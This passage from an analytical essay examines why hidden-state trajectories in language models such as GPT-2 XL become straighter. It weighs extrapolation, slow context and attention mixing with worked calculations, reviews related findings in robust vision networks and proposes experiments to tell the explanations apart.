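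This could affect the comparison between human text and text written by GPT-2 XL. The human versions were the first ten tokens of single sentences, so they never crossed a sentence boundary. The model could finish a sentence and start another, which may have made its path look straighter. He and colleagues measured curvature between words only in the last layer of one model, so it is unknown whether the middle layers of GPT-2 XL show the same drop. Excluding continuations that contain the end of a sentence would remove the problem.

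## Prediction or smoothing: what else could lower the angle

Neither the brain scans nor the reading times establish that people or models use a path's direction. There is good evidence that curvature drops in language models, but at least three processes could cause the drop.

One explanation for the lower angle is extrapolation, in which the model straightens the path so that it can predict the next hidden state and convert that prediction into a word. Hosseini and Fedorenko favour this explanation but also name an alternative, slow context. Keeping track of things that outlast a single token, such as an unfinished phrase or the current topic, helps a model predict text. Hidden states that carry this information change more slowly, which lowers the angle indirectly. The third possibility is mixing. Attention adds material from earlier tokens to each hidden state, so neighbouring states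 overlap and the path bends less, whether or not the bend matters for prediction.

All three processes depend on training, because a model learns to keep context or mix tokens only if doing so reduces its loss. They differ in whether the model uses the straightness to predict. If it extrapolates, it should predict worse when its paths become more bent, even if the hidden states keep all their information. If slowly changing context or mixing lowers the angle instead, the bend itself should not affect the predictions.

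### What an angle below 120° means

A short calculation shows how little the angle reveals about its cause. Suppose all hidden states have the same average squared length, measured from their common mean. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between neighbouring states and ρ₂ the correlation between states two tokens apart. The same steps that gave 120° for unrelated points now give

cosine = −1/2 + (ρ₁ − ρ₂) / (2(1 − ρ₁))

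The angle is below 120° when ρ₁ is greater than ρ₂, meaning that neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than tokens two apart do. Any process that makes similarity fade with distance therefore lowers the angle. Content that every token in a sentence shares equally has no effect, because it raises both correlations by the same amount and cancels when one state is subtracted from the next.

In the simplest case, similarity fades by the same factor ρ with each token, so ρ₂ = ρ₁². The formula then reduces to −(1 − ρ)/2, the same expression used to convert slow brain responses into angles. A neighbour correlation of about 0.32 gives a cosine of −0.34 and an angle of 110°, the average in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. On such a path, as in the model of the brain responses, the direction of the last step does not help with prediction.

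Real hidden states also contain details specific to their own token. Suppose one part of the state fades geometrically and the rest is unrelated from token to token. To bring the angle down to 110°, the fading part must make up at least 73% of the variance, and at that minimum its similarity has to halve in less than two tokens. The slow-context explanation therefore works best for context that lasts about as long as a phrase. A topic that lasts for a paragraph lowers the angle much less. If it accounted for half the variance and faded by 1% per token, the angle would be 119.7°.

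### How mixing bends a path less

Mixing can produce the same angle with even less structure. If we start with a series of unrelated token vectors and add to each one 0.26 times the previous token's original vector, the path through the results has an angle of 110°. The next token is still unpredictable, because the original vectors are unrelated.

Averaging over more tokens lowers the angle further. If each state is the running average of all the vectors so far, the angle is 90°. To see why, call the running average after k tokens mₖ and the next token's vector uₖ₊₁. The step to the new average is

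mₖ₊₁ − mₖ = (uₖ₊₁ − mₖ) / (k + 1)

In the dot product of two consecutive steps, the newest vector of the first step contributes a negative term, because it is now part of the average that the second step moves away from. The overlap between the old and new averages contributes a positive term of the same size, so the terms cancel and the steps are at a right angle.

A transformer also keeps each token's own vector, which strongly affects the angle. Adding the running average to that vector with equal weight, roughly as an untrained network does, leaves the angle at the tenth token above 119°.

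One round of plain averaging doesn't lower the angle below 90°, but a transformer has many layers. If one layer replaces each vector with the average of the last five, and a later layer does the same to the results, the angle for unrelated vectors falls to 46°. Repeating the last step then predicts the next state with an error of 0.78 step lengths, which is better than predicting no change, even though the next token is still completely unpredictable. This works only because most of the next state consists of tokens that the model has already read.

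This example suggests that even a successful test of extrapolation may show only that the model's next hidden state retains predictable information about earlier text. Extrapolation matters for language modelling only if the extrapolated state contains information about the next token.

Mixing lowers the angle only if the copied material overlaps with the directions in which tokens already differ. If attention rotates the previous token's vector into unrelated directions before adding it, the result combines two separate random paths, each with an angle of 120°, and the combined angle is also 120°. Attention in a trained model does transform vectors before adding them, so the attention weights alone aren't enough to calculate how much mixing straightens the trajectory.

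### A straight drift under the noise

The extrapolation hypothesis needs some part of the path to keep going in the same direction. Let each hidden state be the sum of a steady drift and scatter that is unrelated from one token to the next. If the drift makes up a fraction f of the average squared step length, then

cosine = (3f − 1) / 2

With f at about 0.105, the angle is again 110°. So a perfectly straight drift under heavy noise, similarity that fades geometrically and copying from the previous token can all give the same average angle. They come apart when one measures the angle on every second or every fifth token instead of on neighbours:

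| Process, set to give 110° between neighbouring tokens | Every second token | Every fifth token |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity fades geometrically | 117° | 120° |
| Each state copies part of the previous token | 120° | 120° |
| Steady drift plus unrelated scatter | 91° | 52° |

Over longer stretches, the scatter stays constant while the drift adds up, so the path looks straighter. Short-range similarity disappears over the same stretches, and the angle returns to chance level. This measurement needs only the hidden states that existing studies already extracted.

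A principal component analysis of single sentences should also detect the drift easily. The drift makes up only a tenth of the squared step length, but it would account for about three quarters of the spread of the points in a 12-token sentence.

### Does continuing the last step work?

At 110°, repeating the last step gives about 2.7 times the squared error of predicting no change. If "linear extrapolation" means continuing the line through the last two full hidden states, it would be a poor method for GPT-2 XL even at the layers where the path is straightest.

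A model could do better by using attention to fit a line to more of the text. In the drift example, a line fitted to the last three or four states still does worse than predicting no change. A line fitted to five or more does better, and with ten its squared error is about a third lower. Extrapolation at 110° is therefore possible in principle if the drift exists and lasts for at least about five tokens. The drift must also differ from sentence to sentence, because one that only marks position in the text would be just as straight but would carry no information about the next word.

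Barenholtz argues that the model doesn't use its trajectory at all, because the path's direction fades quickly in layer 6 of the small GPT-2. His result limits how strong a drift like the one in the example could be. A drift strong enough to lower the angle from 120° to 110° would give an average cosine of about 0.18 between the line through three words and a step two or three words later. Barenholtz measured 0.08. He ignored the sign of each cosine, which can only make the average larger, so the signed average is at most 0.08. A drift at that limit would lower the angle to about 116°.

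A steady drift in the whole hidden state can therefore explain less than half of a 10° drop, if the example describes that layer fairly. The estimate comes from one layer of a small model, with one point per word, and middle layers of larger models could behave differently. Weak persistence also doesn't rule out extrapolation along a path that curves regularly. King and colleagues acknowledge that a single angle leaves out much of what makes a path predictable, including how many dimensions it occupies, how fast the state moves and whether nearby paths lead to similar predictions.

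### Splitting the hidden state into predictable and novel parts

Extrapolation is still possible if the model extrapolates only a nearly straight part of the hidden state and uses the other dimensions for details of the current token.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, developed a method that comes close to looking for such a part. It splits each hidden state into a predictable part, which is a weighted combination of what the earlier states contain, and a novel part, which is the remainder. They trained the method on a billion hidden states from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights.

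In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed when a new event began. It closely matched the slowly changing half of the model's signal (a similarity of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) but not the fast half (0.18). The novel part showed the opposite pattern, with a similarity of 0.19 to the slow half and 0.75 to the fast half. Lubana and colleagues also plotted the first 350 tokens of chat conversations as paths in two dimensions. The predictable part followed a smooth curve with a tortuosity, or amount of winding, of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the novel part. They connect this smoothness to temporal straightening.

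The result supports the idea that a jagged path contains a slow, smooth component, but it isn't evidence of extrapolation, for three reasons.

The smoothness comes partly from the method, which forms the predictable part by averaging over earlier tokens with attention weights. Such averages change slowly even when the tokens are unrelated, so finding that this part is smooth doesn't show that the language model itself created a smooth path.

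The term "predictable" is also too strong, because the method uses the current hidden state to decide which earlier states to combine. The predictable part is what the method can rebuild from earlier states once the current token is known. A forecast would have to use the earlier states alone.

Finally, the team drew the paths with UMAP, which keeps close neighbours together in a flat picture but doesn't preserve angles. A smooth curve in the picture may have sharp turns in the model's space.

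A further difficulty is that the predictable part makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstructed state by length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, against about 65% for the novel part. Much of the predictable part must therefore be content that hardly varies, which cancels when one state is subtracted from the next to get the steps. If 17% of the variance faded geometrically and the rest were unrelated, the angle would fall by less than 2°. Trained alone, the predictable part explained up to 40% of the variance, which would allow a drop of about 4°. These limits are rough because they apply one model's figures to a simplified path. They suggest that slowly changing context of this kind could contribute to straightening but not account for all of it.

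Lubana and colleagues also edited the model's states while it read a random walk on a small graph of words. They replaced the last token's state with that of another word, but only along the directions that the predictable part had revealed. For four of the nine words, the next-word predictions changed as the graph required. The same edit with the novel part, or with features from standard methods, didn't work. The predictable part thus seems to carry information that the model uses. But the edit changed the state's position, which is only weak evidence about whether the model follows the direction of the path.

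The predictable part no longer dominated about 81% of the way through a Llama model. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that could interfere with the next prediction, which fits the rise in curvature near the output.

### Vision networks that straighten without predicting

Some image classifiers straighten paths without any training on prediction. In *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, Tahereh Toosi and Elias Issa compared several copies of one 50-layer image classifier, using the clips from the original experiments on human vision. Some copies had been trained to classify images despite random noise, and others despite small changes designed to mislead them (adversarial training). None of the copies was trained on video. These two kinds of robust copy kept the path straighter than it was in the pixels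 through to the later layers, while the standard classifier, an untrained one and one trained without labels did not.

The straight paths were useful for a task the networks hadn't been trained on, estimating the frames in the middle of a clip. Toosi and Issa took the internal states for the first and last frames, picked points on the line between them and converted these back into images. The results resembled the real frames more closely with the robust networks than with the standard one. But the robust networks were less accurate at classifying undisturbed images. The standard network was right 75% of the time, the adversarially trained copies 48% to 63% and the noise-trained copies 11% to 39%.

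Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, found the same effect of adversarial training in a wider range of classifiers. Every adversarially trained network had lower curvature at its output than its ordinary counterpart, and in most of them the output path was straighter than the path in pixel space. On videos unlike their training images, the adversarially trained networks' probability for the correct label also varied less from frame to frame.

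Other kinds of robustness didn't help. Networks that do well on blurred or otherwise degraded photographs didn't straighten the clips, and neither did networks designed to be insensitive to small shifts. These failures are hard to reconcile with Toosi and Issa's results for noise-trained networks, so robustness in general can't explain the straightening.

The drift example suggests why some robust networks might straighten films. Objects move smoothly, but pixel values also jump for reasons that don't matter to recognition. A network that learns to ignore small changes may suppress the jumps and keep the motion. If drift plus scatter gives a path an angle of 110°, halving the size of the scatter lowers the angle to 91°. This involves no prediction, and no mixing over time either, because these networks process each frame separately.

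Whether language models do something similar depends on whether text has an underlying drift for them to uncover. The vision results therefore don't show that straightening in language models is unrelated to prediction. They do remove one argument for the link, that straightening had appeared only in systems that predict.

By contrast, Harrington and colleagues found that the benefit of adversarial training didn't extend to networks trained to predict the next video frame, a task for which they conclude that straight representations are unfavourable. They also argue that a straight output path would be a disadvantage for networks that label every pixel of an image whenever something moves, because the output has to follow the details of each frame. Straightness may also be a disadvantage in the last layers of a language model, since they have to produce a different word at each step.

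### What the controls exclude

Most of the experiments on language models were designed to show that straightening is real and learned. They do this well, but they hardly distinguish between the possible causes:

| Finding | Extrapolation | Slow context | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained copies don't straighten paths | Fits | Fits | Fits, if attention must learn which tokens to mix |
| Shuffled text follows a less straight path | Fits | Fits | Fits, if attention depends on content |
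| Disabling early attention reduces straightening | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| BERT straightens paths without predicting forwards | Needs an extra assumption | Fits | Fits |
| Nudges that bend the path raise uncertainty | Fits | Fits, if the nudge weakens the context | Fits, if the nudge changes the mixture |
| Rewarding or penalising curvature barely changes the loss | Counts against it | Fits | Fits |

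Shuffling a passage keeps its words and so, roughly, its topic. If slow context such as topic were the main cause of the straightening, the path should remain nearly as straight, but Hosseini and colleagues found that it becomes less straight. This suggests that context that depends on word order over short distances matters more, which agrees with the calculation that similarity has to fade within a few tokens.

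The only evidence against extrapolation in the table comes from BERT and the models trained with a curvature term. Neither case is decisive, because BERT may interpolate, and the curvature term was weak and the models were small. However, no row is stronger evidence for extrapolation than for both alternatives. The nudges come closest, but they changed the content of the hidden state as well as the angle.

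### Tests that would separate the explanations

As a test, Hosseini and Fedorenko proposed training models on artificial sequences that differ in how much of the past matters for the next token. If straightening appeared in all the models, it would support next-state prediction. If it appeared only where long contexts matter, slow context would be the better explanation.

Varying only the length of the context would leave mixing untested, because a longer context usually gives neighbouring tokens more in common. The design could separate all three if it also varied which tokens matter:

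| What the next token depends on | Extrapolation | Slow context | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current token only | Straighter | No change | No change |
| The last two tokens | Straighter | Little change | Straighter |
| The current token and the one eight places back | Straighter | No change | Little change |
| A hidden state that changes every few tokens | Straighter | Straighter | Straighter |

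In the third case, the model has to use attention, but each token needs information from a different earlier token than its neighbour does, so mixing in that information doesn't make neighbours alike. In the first case, the influence of earlier tokens must fade quickly. A random walk on a grid wouldn't work because the position on the grid changes slowly, even though the next word depends only on the current one.

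A bent path in the first case would be only mild evidence against the hypothesis, because a model that can look up the answer from a pair of tokens doesn't have to extrapolate. A straight path in the first or third case would be hard to explain without the hypothesis.

One could also test mixing in an existing model by running GPT-2 XL on ordinary text, saving its attention weights, and then applying the same weights and matrices to unrelated random vectors in place of the tokens. If the angle still fell by ten degrees, mixing would be enough to explain the drop. If it stayed near 120°, the straightening would have to come from the content of the text or from the feed-forward parts.

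The most direct way to test for extrapolation is to fit two predictors of the next hidden state on one set of texts, one using only the current state and the other also using the last few steps, and compare them on another set. Because the fitted weights can differ between dimensions, this would detect a straight path even if it occupied only a small part of the space. If adding the steps improved the prediction, that would show that direction carries information about the next state. The example of repeated averaging shows why that isn't enough, so the predicted state should also be tested on how well it identifies the next token. If it does no better than the current state, extrapolating wouldn't help the model predict that token.
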